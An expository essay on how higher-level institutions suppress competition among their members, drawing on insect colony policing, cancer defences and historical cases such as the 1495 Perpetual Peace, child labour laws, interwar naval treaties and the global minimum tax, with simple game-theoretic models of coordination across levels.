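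A comparison of the honeybee with nine species of wasp helps separate the effect of policing from that of kinship. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related. In colonies with a queen, the pattern is reversed. Kinship restrains workers when nobody polices them, but policing restrains them more, and it is more effective among less closely related workers. Frank's model likewise predicts more policing where relatedness is low.

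Relatedness does not fully explain why workers destroy one another's eggs. They also do so in some species whose queens mate only once, perhaps because workers that lay eggs do less work. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (2010) reports that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* tolerate one another's eggs in young colonies and destroy them in large ones, although relatedness is the same in both.

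Policing fails when workers cannot reach or recognise the offender. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by rationing their food, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens are no larger than workers and grow in the same kind of sealed cell, so workers cannot use food to control them. Up to 20% of females become queens, but the colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the rest. Some Cape honeybee workers evade policing by laying eggs that other workers do not destroy, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble the queen's.

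Successful policing does not necessarily make a colony more productive. Frank points out that egg policing only changes whose sons the colony raises. The colony gains if workers that can no longer breed put that effort into colony work instead, but he found no direct evidence that they had evolved to do so.

### Why defences against cancer need upkeep

A body's cells begin almost identical but mutate as they divide. A mutant that divides faster than its neighbours spreads at their expense, so cancer is a case of selection inside the body. The body has several defences against it. Abnormal cells may destroy themselves, immune cells kill others, and many cell lines can divide only a limited number of times. Bodies also confine stem cells, which produce new tissue, to particular places. *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) compares these controls to those in honeybee colonies and describes them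 as unlikely to suppress conflict completely.

A shared fate restrains a group's members only if the consequences arrive soon enough to affect which members multiply. A cancer usually dies with the body it kills, but this does not prevent cancer, because many generations of cells can live and die within one human lifetime. A fast-growing line can spread for years before it kills its host.

Because new mutations keep appearing, a body has to maintain its defences throughout its life. Larger bodies also need better defences. Humans undergo far more cell divisions than mice, yet the two species have roughly the same incidence of cancer. The biologist Leonard Nunney proposes that this is because larger and longer-lived animals have evolved stricter controls on cell growth.

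### Rules that can themselves evolve

*Studies On Slack* argues that an outer level can restrain an inner one only if it enforces rules on the inner level and depends on how that level behaves. A body does both with its cells. Alexander adds that the rules must be open to selection. Within one lifetime, selection favours mutant cells that escape the body's controls, but over many generations it favours genomes that build better ones.

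Alexander contrasts this with an imaginary species that suffers a deadly solar flare once in an eon. A shield against the flare would make an animal need 1% more food. Between flares, unshielded animals outbreed shielded ones, so almost no animal has a shield when the next flare comes. Every animal would be safer under a rule that all must have shields, but the species has no shared rules that selection could improve.

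He also cites an experiment in which biologists favoured groups of insects that kept their numbers low, and the insects evolved to eat one another's young. One reader looked up the original 1976 study and replied that some groups had instead become slower to mature or less fertile, so selection between groups had produced some restraint without shared rules. The reader suggested that inbreeding might have made the members of each group genetically alike, which would be closer to how an organism starts from a single cell than to policing.

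Alexander applies the same idea to universities. Researchers whose jobs come up for review every year have to publish quickly, while those with tenure (a permanent post) can spend years on a difficult problem. If tenure leads to better research, competition between universities should spread the practice.

The same reader objected that this does not fit the history. The first university dates from 1088, but tenure became common only from the middle of the 19th century, when teachers organised to demand it. Universities that adopted it were often centuries old, so its spread cannot be explained by universities without it dying out. Academics seem to have imposed tenure on their universities. Tenure might also help a university mainly by attracting famous academics and their grants from other universities, without improving research overall.

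The objection does not rule out selection by imitation, since universities could have copied tenure from more successful rivals. But Alexander gives no evidence that they did. He presents his account as a possibility, and doubts that universities' rules are as refined as the body's defences against cancer.

### When a colony counts as adapted

Few insect colonies suppress internal competition completely. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, ask when biologists can justifiably treat a colony as a single agent that maximises its own reproduction. They prove six links between the Price equation and the mathematics of optimisation. One is that selection changes nothing when every colony is doing as well as it can. Another is that when all colonies do equally badly, a better kind could spread from small numbers.

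All six links hold if each colony has one breeding queen and completely sterile workers. The within-group term of the Price equation is then zero, and only differences between colonies affect which genes spread. The workers need not be close relatives of the queen, because any relatedness above zero lets selection act on the genes through which workers affect the colony.

If workers can lay eggs or several queens breed, selection inside the colony returns and all six links fail. Biologists have found single queens with a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and ants. Honeybee queens lack a complete monopoly, though at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. Cooperation requires much less than a complete monopoly, because a colony without one can still prevent nearly all internal competition.

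### What a human counterpart would need

AI agents can be near-identical copies of one another, but people cannot make themselves genetically identical. In Frank's model, unrelated members are the most selfish but also gain the most from policing. To suppress competition among themselves, people would therefore depend on enforcement, with rules that bind even those who want to escape them. Workers of two Asian honeybee species evade policing by laying eggs in other colonies that have lost their queens. Similarly, a company can move to a country with weaker rules.

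Enforcers also have to detect violations. A rule requiring safety tests will do little if nobody outside a firm can tell whether it ran them, just as *Melipona* workers cannot control what happens in a sealed cell. Enforcers need watching too. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) note in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* that anyone strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to rob the people they are supposed to protect. In their model, enforcers can use reputations to police one another.

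Members must also share their group's fate for long enough. A worker bee has almost no way to gain except through her colony, but an executive can collect a bonus and leave before a product's faults appear.

Finally, better rules can evolve without a designer only if there are many groups with different rules and strong enough competition between them. There are vast numbers of bodies and bee colonies but few states, so people would have to design most rules for states. Competition between groups would also favour only rules that help a group win. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that societies imposed monogamy partly because it reduced sexual rivalry among young men, whom they needed as warriors. If he was right, these societies suppressed competition among their members to fight other societies more effectively.

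## When have human institutions stopped races beneath them, and at what cost?

Richard Alexander's account of monogamy has a counterpart in the history of government. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states took shape largely because their rulers kept fighting one another. War required soldiers and money, so rulers disarmed powerful subjects, taxed the rest, and set up courts so that people would stop settling quarrels by force. Anderson's *Ideas in action* summarises a later stage, between about 1700 and 1850, when states built mass armies out of their own citizens, which required them to bring both the troops and the tax collectors into their own administrations.

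In Tilly's thesis, rulers faced both selection and incentive pressure. Those who raised too little money lost wars and sometimes their states, and others copied the winners to avoid the same fate. If he was right, a race between states suppressed many of the races inside each one. He still compared rulers to racketeers, who charge for protection against dangers they partly create.

Five cases suggest how widely the thesis applies: private war in the Holy Roman Empire, child labour in Prussia and in the United States, battleship building between the world wars, and tax cutting by countries that want to attract companies. The important questions in each case are what the race was, who stopped it and why, who lost by it, and whether the result lasted.

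### Private war in the Holy Roman Empire

In the fifteenth century, the Holy Roman Empire contained hundreds of princes, bishops, knights and cities under an elected king. Custom allowed a noble with a grievance to declare a feud, then burn the other side's villages and seize its castles, so anyone who disarmed alone risked attack.

On 7 August 1495, at an assembly in Worms, King Maximilian I proclaimed the Perpetual Peace, which abolished feuds throughout the Empire. Baumbach notes in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* that similar bans had appeared several times since 1467, but only the one at Worms was permanent. The king and a small group of princes also set up a new supreme court, the Imperial Chamber Court, to hear the disputes that people had previously fought over.

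The king had no police force to send after offenders, so the law let others punish them. Under the text, which Brady translates in *Documents on the Reform of the Empire*, anyone who broke the peace became an outlaw, and other people could seize outlaws and their property without legal liability. Alliances that would have protected outlaws became void. An outlaw's fiefs, the lands he held from a lord, went back to that lord for as long as the outlaw lived. Neighbours and lords therefore stood to gain by enforcing the ban, much as honeybee workers gain by eating one another's eggs.

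As Tilly's thesis would predict, the preamble gives as its reason that unbelievers now rule up to the Empire's borders and that the losses will continue unless the Empire establishes law and order at home. Baumbach likewise describes the assembly as a negotiation over both defence against the Turks and peace at home.

But according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *No more robber barons*, the princes and cities wanted more security in their own territories and persuaded Maximilian to act. The ban fell mainly on the lesser nobles, who had kept their castles and continued to feud while the princes built up courts and officials. The preamble was addressed to people whose consent and money the king needed, so it is better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of what moved them. The Ottoman threat, already decades old by 1495, probably helped the reform along, but the princes' interest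 in disarming the lesser nobles better explains who gained and who lost.

The peace placed heavy burdens on some people. The law ordered anyone who met soldiers without a lord to arrest them, have them tortured for information and confiscate everything they owned. A suspect who refused to appear and swear innocence counted as guilty. The same assembly introduced the Common Penny, the Empire's first direct tax, to pay for order at home and war against the Turks. Someone with property worth 1,000 florins owed one florin (0.1%), while someone with property worth 10 florins owed a twenty-fourth of a florin (about 0.4%). People with more than 1,000 florins could decide how much extra to pay. The law charged Jews a florin for every man, woman and child, and divided the total among them by wealth.

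The ban took decades to enforce, and feuds continued well into the sixteenth century. But it was never repealed, and the court sat until the Empire ended in 1806. The tax did much worse. The Empire last renewed it in 1544, then went back to an older system in which each prince and city paid for a fixed number of troops.

This outcome does not fit easily with the idea that war builds strong central states. The Empire suppressed private war without a large army of its own or a lasting direct tax, and hundreds of small territories survived inside it for three centuries. The ban did not affect everyone equally, because princes kept the means to fight one another. They did so in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, on a scale beyond the means of any feuding knight.

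### War and hierarchy in a network model

The princes of 1495 accepted a court above them partly because the alternative looked more dangerous. Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and war*, built a computer model of the same choice among modern states. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a weaker state gives up some autonomy in exchange for security from a stronger one. The weaker state provides what they call tribute, which might be money, military bases or a change of policy. In the model, the threat of war leads states to join hierarchies, which then change what states can gain by fighting.

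An example with invented numbers shows why a state might pay. Two states dispute something worth 1, and each would have an even chance of winning a war over it. State A would lose 0.2 from the fighting itself. State B would lose either 0.05 or 0.45, and A does not know which. A makes a demand, which B can accept or reject by going to war.

If war would cost B 0.05, B expects to get 0.45 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.55. If war would cost B 0.45, it expects only 0.05 and will concede up to 0.95. A can demand 0.55 and be sure of an agreement, or demand 0.95 and get an agreement half the time and a war the other half, for an average of 0.625. A therefore takes the risk, and half of such disputes end in war.

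Now suppose A joins a hierarchy whose leader shares intelligence about B. A can then demand 0.55 or 0.95, depending on what it learns. B accepts either way, and A's average rises to 0.75. A gains by joining if the tribute is less than 0.125 per dispute. The leader can also help by making war more damaging to B, so that B concedes more.

The full model has 200 states, three of which can lead a hierarchy. States differ both in their material interests and in their views about how countries should be governed, and they are more likely to quarrel the further apart they are. A state's tribute is

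t = (T − z) × |s − s_h|

where T is the leader's full price, z is the state's strategic value to the leader, and |s − s_h| is the distance between their views on government. Like-minded states therefore join cheaply, and so do those with something the leader badly wants. Van Beek and colleagues give the example of Saudi Arabia, whose oil has brought it close relations with the United States despite a very different system of government. They let each simulation run for 50 rounds, changed one thing, ran it for 50 more, and repeated this 200 times.

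When war became more costly or its costs less certain, more states joined hierarchies. This may explain why international orders so often follow great wars. Hierarchies better at informing or defending their members had fewer wars, both among members and with other hierarchies. When disputes about government became more important, wars inside hierarchies fell but wars between them rose. This happened because states already likely to fight had sorted themselves into different blocs, not because the blocs had made their members more hostile. Rival blocs can therefore reflect an existing danger of war rather than create it.

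The model also suggests that peace can weaken the hierarchy that maintains it. If states see war as less harmful as memories of the last great war fade, fewer of them will make sacrifices for protection, and wars will become more common. But membership is worth more when many other states belong, which slows the decline by keeping states in a hierarchy they would now find too weak to join.

Joining a hierarchy is not always peaceful, because one reason to join is to strike harder bargains with outsiders. As fewer outsiders remain, members have less to gain from them, so a hierarchy that grows this way tends to stop growing before it includes everyone.

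Van Beek and colleagues match most of their results to published research on real wars, but a model built to explain known patterns should reproduce at least some of them. The model also leaves out much that mattered in 1495. Its states join freely, whereas the knights of the Empire had little choice. And because the model has no people inside its states, it cannot show which people pay the tribute.

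### Prussia's child labour law of 1839

In 1824 the Prussian education minister, Karl von Altenstein, asked officials in ten industrial districts about children in factories. They reported that children as young as six worked at night and that working days of 11 to 14 hours were common. A mill owner who sent the children home had to hire adults at higher wages, and parents who kept a child out of the mill gave up income that their neighbours had.

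Prussia limited child labor in 1839, before any other state in continental Europe. The law barred children under nine from factories and mines. It limited those under 16 to ten hours a day, banned them from night work, and required them to have three years of schooling before they started work.

The Marxist historian Jürgen Kuczynski argued that Prussia passed the law to protect children because factories were ruining its future soldiers, an explanation other historians call the "cannon fodder thesis". If he was right, the law is a clear case of a race between states suppressing a race inside one. In 1828 Lieutenant General Heinrich von Horn reported to King Frederick William III that industrial districts could not fill their quotas of recruits, and mentioned that factories there put children to work at night. The king ordered his ministers to consider what could be done.

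The rest of the record gives this thesis little support. The government had started to investigate child labour in 1817, eleven years before Horn's report. After the king's order, the ministers did nothing for years. Dörr, Grawe and Obinger (2020), in *The Military Origins of Labor Protection Legislation in Imperial Germany*, consider the importance of Horn's report, which no longer exists, greatly exaggerated. They found that the army took no part in the later debates, and that speakers who used the military argument merely referred back to Horn. The army even had child workers in its orphanage at Potsdam.

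Prussia was not short of soldiers either. According to Dörr and colleagues, until at least 1864 the army drafted fewer men than its examiners found fit. In the ten years before the law, the share of recruits rejected as unfit fell from 9% to 6%. By a broader count, the unfit share was 37.2% in 1831 and 37.6% in 1854, so the law made no visible difference. Some industrial cities had very high unfit shares, but rural Pomerania's was even higher if temporarily unfit men are included. Vögele and Liczbińska (2023), who also used draft examinations, found no clear evidence that child labour directly harmed health. This is surprising given what officials reported in 1824, and draft examinations would miss any children who died before reaching draft age.

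Anderson found in government letters and drafts that the officials who wrote the law had other aims. Altenstein wanted educated citizens with a shared spirit. Ernst von Bodelschwingh, the Rhineland governor whose proposal became the law, feared that children who grew up without schooling would one day riot. Textile workers in Aachen had already rioted in 1830. Interior minister Gustav von Rochow did stress military concerns when he presented the bill to the king, who had raised them himself in 1828. But the king's order confirming the law, the *Allerhöchste Kabinetsorder vom 6. April 1839*, mentions only a long-felt need that the Rhineland's assembly had particularly emphasised.

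The evidence better supports a broader version of the military explanation. War between states shaped the officials who began the reform, even though a shortage of recruits did not produce the law. Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 brought to power the reformers who taught Altenstein to see schooling as the way to rebuild the country, and the first official inquiry, in 1817, had already cited military service as one reason for the state to intervene.

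Commercial rivalry between states worked against it. Altenstein wanted to draft a law in 1825, but the interior minister, Friedrich von Schuckmann, refused because he feared that Prussian manufacturers would lose out to English ones. Every minister concerned had to agree, so his refusal blocked the law. When the king intervened in 1828, Schuckmann replied that Altenstein's demanding high schools also produced weaklings. Manufacturers in the Rhineland's assembly raised English competition again in 1837. By then Britain had tightened its own rules with the Factory Act of 1833, and the drafters in Berlin took care not to go beyond them.

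The law of 1839 was weaker than Altenstein had proposed. He had wanted half-days for everyone under 14 and local commissions to enforce the rules, but the law had no system of inspection. Poor families bore much of the cost. In the town of Sieg, parents demonstrated outside the mayor's house because they were losing their children's wages. The law did not hurt every manufacturer. Johannes Schuchard, who campaigned for it in the assembly, belonged to a shrinking group of textile makers who gave out work to people at home. The law restricted the factories he competed with but exempted home workers, as well as farms.

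The number of factory workers under 14 in Prussia fell from 31,000 in 1846 to 12,600 in 1858. Machines may have replaced some of them, but child labour grew in the neighbouring Kingdom of Saxony, which used the same machines and had no child labour law until 1861. In 1846, children made up 13.4% of spinning-mill workers in the kingdom and 5.1% in the Prussian province of Saxony. The two places may have differed in other ways, and much of the fall came after Prussia tightened its law in the 1850s. Still, the comparison suggests that even a law without inspectors had some effect.

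### Child labour in the United States

American reformers faced a similar problem with more levels, because mills competed with each other and the states that might have regulated them competed for industry. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) describes a 1905 attempt in North Carolina to raise the minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who could not read. Three quarters of the state's spinners were under 14. The president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association declared that a minimum age of 14 would close every mill in the state, and the bill got no votes.

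In 1916 Congress tried to limit child labor in all the states at once. It banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14, or that had 14- and 15-year-olds work more than eight hours a day or at night. Roland Dagenhart, whose two young sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the law.

The report of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) records the government's argument that states were free in theory to limit child labour but "were not entirely free agents", because they competed with one another. A state that wanted to set limits met the objection that its manufacturers could not then compete with those in neighbouring states. The government said that legislatures had repealed good laws and postponed others for this reason alone. A state could not protect itself even by banning goods made with child labour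 at its own border, because its products would still compete with those cheaper goods in other states and in the ports.

The government thought manufacturers were probably wrong to believe that child labour was cheaper, but they did believe it and kept telling legislators so, and that was enough to stop reform. The evidence in Schuman's history is mixed. Textile mills could hire a child for $2 a week, when a man earned $6 or $7. Yet a Connecticut manufacturer who dismissed 400 child workers found that higher productivity and fewer accidents more than made up for the extra wages. In a 1906 survey, 63% of employers said that children were of no value to their industry. A race can therefore continue even when many of the rivals would lose little by leaving it, as long as each believes otherwise. The belief that child labour was cheaper also suited owners, most of whom opposed regulation whether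 or not they employed children.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that many local laws and conditions could give one state an economic advantage over another, and that Congress had no general power to even out such advantages. He argued that if Congress could control factories by controlling the shipment of their goods, the states would have little power left. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that states could run their own affairs as they liked, but that Congress had the power to regulate commerce across their borders. He found it strange that Congress could ban the shipment of strong drink but not of "the product of ruined lives".

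The majority was defending the states' freedom to decide for themselves, which people also valued. An authority strong enough to stop a race between states can also overrule them on other matters. But although the decision left each state formally free to act, legislators were afraid to use that freedom.

Twenty years passed before Congress set a limit that survived. During the Great Depression, an emergency law allowed industries to agree on codes of fair competition, and the cotton textile code of 1933 abolished child labour in the mills. The court also struck down that law, in 1935. It then began to accept more economic regulation, and in 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act. According to DocsTeach's *Fair Labor Standards Act* (1938), the act banned the employment of children under 16, or under 18 in hazardous jobs, with exceptions. It also introduced a national minimum wage.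 In 1941 the court reversed its earlier decision and praised Holmes's "classic dissent", according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Hammer v. Dagenhart*.

In Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, the act's supporters argue mainly about poverty, unemployment and competition at home, and say little about rival nations. The government's chief labour statistician, Isador Lubin, told Congress that in a depression firms survived by overworking people rather than by being efficient, so decent employers had to do the same. President Franklin Roosevelt added the child labour clause partly because its popularity would help pass the rest of the bill. In early 1938 a poll found 67% of the public in favour of the bill, and two supporters of Roosevelt's policies won primaries in the South. Southern members of Congress who had opposed the bill noticed these results.

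Self-interest also mattered. A congressman from Indiana asked how his state's canneries could compete with those in Georgia, which paid women $4.50 for a week of ten-hour days. Southerners answered that northern businesses wanted to destroy southern industry by law. They won a lower minimum wage for the first year and a promise that officials would consider the South's lower living costs before raising it. Almost all of the 72 amendments Congress considered would have weakened the bill. According to Grossman, the final act covered industries with only about a fifth of the labour force, and its child labour ban excluded most children on farms.

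The act is still in force, but it was only partly responsible for ending child labour in American factories. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with jobs fell from more than 18% in 1890 to below 5% in the 1930 census. State laws, compulsory schooling and new machines had already caused much of the decline. The act mainly prevented states from competing for industry by allowing child labour again.

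Under earlier state laws, employers could obey a limit and still shift the burden to their workers. When Massachusetts cut the working week for women and children from 56 to 54 hours in 1912, mill owners in Lawrence sped up the machines to make up for the lost time. Pay fell with the hours, and the workers went on strike. One of them, Camella Teoli, had gone to work in a mill after her father paid $4 for papers that gave her age as 14. Two weeks after she started, a machine tore off part of her scalp.

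### Naval limits, 1922–1936

After the First World War, no higher authority could bind the countries building battleships the way Congress could bind the American states. The United States, Britain and Japan each planned larger and more expensive fleets because the others did. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many still under construction. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

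The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start any for ten years. The rivals could check on one another fairly well, since battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

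Money was the main motive. Britain had large war debts, the American Congress did not want to pay for the ships it had already approved, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The pressure to stop came from inside the rival countries, from taxpayers and the politicians who answered to them, whereas an outside threat would have pushed them to keep building.

The savings were real, but part of the race moved to other types of ship. The treaty capped the size of individual cruisers at 10,000 tons but not their number, so the navies built more of them. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join that part of the agreement. The Washington treaty also let countries turn some of their unfinished capital ships into aircraft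 carriers, which would matter more than battleships in the next war.

The limits set off a struggle within Japan's navy. Officers who accepted the treaties lost influence to those who saw Japan's lower limit as a humiliation. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi pushed through the 1930 agreement over the objections of the naval general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the following year. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and in December 1934 gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Both treaties' limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year, Japan had begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

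Fifteen years of restraint was a considerable achievement for rivals with no authority above them. But the treaties depended on every major naval power still preferring them to a race, because they contained no mechanism to stop a country from leaving if it changed its mind.

### The global minimum tax

Countries can also compete by taxing companies less. Each cut may attract profits from abroad, and other countries then cut their own rates to get them back. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the average corporate tax rate across the countries it tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. Governments had to find the money elsewhere or spend less.

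In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenues of at least €750 million. The rule needs no world tax authority. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. Its home country can collect the missing 10, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country therefore gains little by undercutting the rest, and it might as well collect the 10 itself. For this reason, several countries that had long attracted companies with low taxes, including Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore, introduced top-up taxes of their own. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the rule lowers the temptation to defect, even for countries that never signed up.

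Governments acted mainly to raise revenue. The American government of the time, which planned to raise its own corporate tax, also wanted other countries to stop undercutting it. Low-tax countries lost one of their few advantages over larger countries, and companies had to follow very complicated rules.

The agreement left room for competition from the start. Companies can exclude a certain return on their wages and physical assets before the top-up applies, so a country can still offer a low rate to a business that builds a factory there. The rules also treat some tax credits more like subsidies than tax cuts, so governments can use them to give back part of what they collect.

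American companies later received a larger exemption. The United States never adopted the agreed rules, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump declared that the deal had no force there. Congress considered a new tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main rules, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026, citing the United States' own minimum taxes. These companies still owe the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. But if a low-tax country charges no top-up tax, other countries can no longer collect the difference from them under the agreed rules.

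The low-tax country then has less reason to collect the money itself, and a company benefits from having its headquarters in the United States. Unlike the naval treaties, the agreement has not collapsed. It still binds many companies, and countries that already have top-up taxes may keep them for the revenue. But the United States, the largest economy, obtained different terms by threatening the other countries, and no higher authority could stop it.

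### Which suppressions came from a race one level up

| Race | Effect of rivalry one level up | Who paid | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feuds in the Empire | Helped, alongside the princes' own interests | Knights, unemployed soldiers, taxpayers | From 1495 until 1806, with weak enforcement at first |
| Child labour in Prussia | Military rivalry helped a little; trade with England delayed the law | Poor families, some factory owners | Prussia tightened it in the 1850s |
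| Child labour in the United States | Rivalry between states delayed limits for decades | Poor families, low-wage employers, state governments | Since 1938 |
| Battleships | No level above | Shipbuilders, naval officers | 1922 to 1936 |
| Corporate tax cuts | No level above | Low-tax countries, large companies | Partly in force, with an American exemption since 2026 |

Only the ban on feuds comes close to the pattern in Tilly's thesis, and even there the outside threat was only part of the cause, because princes also wanted to disarm their own nobles. In both child labour cases, competition for trade between countries or between American states did more to delay the limit than to bring it about. Prussia waited for England to act and then went no further. The Americans moved the decision to the federal government, which covered all the competing states. The naval and tax agreements had neither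 a common government nor a common enemy to support them, and they weakened when one powerful country decided that it could do better outside the common rules.

What people get when an institution suppresses a race also depends on whether a race one level up drives the suppression. A ruler preparing for war wants peace at home and the means to fight abroad, and the assembly of 1495 gave villagers both a ban on feuds and a war tax. The assembly had no such reason to stop wars between princes. The child labour laws protected people who added little to anyone's competitive strength, and they came from voters, reformers, officials who feared disorder, and businesses that wanted to weaken a competitor. These motives produced protection with large gaps, and the rules in both Prussia and the United States left out most children who worked on farms.

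These five cases show that people can stop a race without a race between states above it, and that a race between states does not reliably help. In most of the cases, the strongest rivals kept some freedom to compete: the princes kept their armies, the navies kept building cruisers, and the United States kept its companies out of the main tax rules. Because people stopped the race in all five cases, at least for a time, the cases cannot show how often such attempts fail.

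## If each level could coordinate alone, can all of them still fail together?

Rivals at several levels can all fail to coordinate even if each level could have coordinated alone, but this depends on what "alone" means. It may mean that a level could coordinate if competition at the other levels were already settled. Prussia's interior minister treated English restraint as a condition for Prussian restraint when he blocked a child labour law in 1825 for fear of English competition. "Alone" may also mean that a level could coordinate while competition at the other levels continues, as the assembly at Worms did when it banned feuds during the wars with the Ottomans.

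All the levels can fail together if each can coordinate only after the other races have ended, because they may all wait for one another. If each could coordinate while the others were still racing, any of them could start immediately, so they could not all be stuck. Some might still fail later, because an agreement at one level can make another harder to reach. In the contest models, for example, ending competition within pairs doubled the spending on competition between pairs. The compounding argument therefore works only if "alone" means "after the other races have ended".

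### A pact that depends on a treaty

A small model shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result. Two rival countries are developing the same risky technology, and the firms in one of them are considering a pact to test their products fully. The pact would prevent accident losses of 3 (h), but if the rival state keeps racing, it would also cost the firms 5 in lost business (d). The pact is therefore worth h − d = −2 without a treaty to stop the rival, and h = 3 with one. The firms' government counts the same gains and losses.

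The treaty also depends on the pact. Each government promises that its firms will test fully, and its rival will keep the treaty only if they do. Without a pact, the firms don't test fully, the treaty collapses, and their government has wasted 1 on negotiating it. The table lists the firms' result first.

| | Governments sign a treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms make a pact** | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |
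| **No pact** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If there were a treaty, the firms would make the pact, because their payoff would rise from 0 to 3. If there were a pact, their government would sign the treaty, because its payoff would rise from −2 to 3. So if the rival government's position is similar, each level could coordinate once the other had done so, and nobody would gain by dropping either agreement once both existed. But if neither agreement exists, firms that make a pact alone go from 0 to −2, and a government that signs a treaty alone goes from 0 to −1. Having neither agreement is therefore also stable, although everyone would prefer to have both.

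The pact needs the treaty only because d is larger than h. If the pact prevented harm worth 6, it would be worth 1 without a treaty and 6 with one. The firms would then make the pact whatever the governments did, and the governments could sign a treaty that their firms would keep. A smaller d would have the same effect. For example, if the country barred untested products from its market, the firms' losses might fall from 5 to 2, and the pact would be worth 1 without a treaty. Such a ban helps most when firms sell mainly at home, because it does not protect their exports.

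### Confidence, order and verification

The firms and governments in the model face an assurance problem, in which each side wants to cooperate if it can be sure that the others will. Their situation resembles the stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Having no agreements is only one of the model's two stable outcomes, so the model does not prove that the races must continue.

The firms do not need to be certain of a treaty before they act. If they think a treaty has probability p, the pact is worth 3 − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.4. In general, p must exceed 1 − h/d. An exit clause can lower this threshold. If firms could leave after losing only 0.5 overall, instead of 2, a 15% chance of a treaty would be enough.

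The order in which the governments and firms act also matters. If the governments sign first and the firms can see the treaty, the firms do better by making the pact. Governments that expect this have good reason to sign. The same reasoning works if the firms go first, as long as they cannot quietly withdraw. It makes sense for the level with less at risk to go first, which here is the governments, since they risk 1 and the firms risk 2. The two levels could also write their agreements to take effect on the same day.

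Someone must then be able to check that the rivals comply. Suppose the rival country is keeping the treaty but the firms cannot tell. If the firms think the chance that it is complying is below 40%, they do better to abandon the pact, and the treaty collapses too. Inspection can therefore protect an agreement that nobody wants to break.

The model assumes that each level could coordinate if the other races were settled. But a government might want to race even after its rival had stopped, because it valued military dominance more than safety. Reassurance would then not be enough, and the treaty would need penalties or a lasting relationship that made cheating unattractive. If the governments could not arrange these either, they would be unable to end their race even if the races at every other level were settled.

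### More levels, more conditions

Suppose a value survives only if four agreements hold: one among engineers, one among the firms in each of two countries, and one between the two governments. If each agreement has an independent 80% chance of holding, all four hold only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The value would probably be lost, even though each agreement on its own would probably hold.

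Doubts about other agreements can also stop people from making their own. The firms in the model need at least a 40% chance that all the other agreements they depend on will succeed. If their pact depended on five others, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 33%. The firms would hold back, which would give everyone else a reason to hold back too.

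But the agreements are unlikely to be independent. A serious accident might persuade engineers, firms and governments to coordinate at the same time. An agreement at one level may bind the others, as when the American child labour law of 1938 set one limit for every state and its mills. The table shows how much such links can change the result.

| How the four agreements are related | Chance that all four hold |
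|---|---|
| Each holds or fails independently | 41% |
| Half the time one common cause decides all four; otherwise they are independent | 60% |
| One has an 80% chance and, if it holds, gives each of the others a 95% chance | 69% |
| All four always hold or fail together | 80% |
| No two ever fail at the same time | 20% |

The last row gives the lowest figure because the failures are spread over as many occasions as possible. The calculation also assumes that the value needs all four agreements. If any three were enough, independent agreements would succeed 82% of the time. We can therefore infer little about the chance of success from the number of levels unless we also know how the levels affect one another and how many agreements the value needs.

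### Treaties that need support at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a national leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups. Those at the domestic table need not compete with one another as firms do, but they must be able to stop the leader from carrying out a deal.

Putnam calls the set of deals that people at home would accept a country's win-set. A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose two governments are negotiating a compulsory testing period. One country's legislature will accept anything up to six months, and the other's insists on at least three, so they can agree on any period from three to six. If the second legislature raises its minimum to five months, its government can expect a longer period than before. If it raises the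 minimum to seven, no treaty is possible. Strict demands at home can improve a government's bargaining position or prevent a deal.

They also create a risk that Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader who wants to keep a promise cannot get the necessary support. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. Governments that fear such a failure may demand more in return or decline to negotiate. In 1974, the United States tried to reassure its partners with a law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote in Congress on later trade deals. Approval need not be democratic, and Putnam mentions the special role of Japan's military in approving the naval treaty of 1930.

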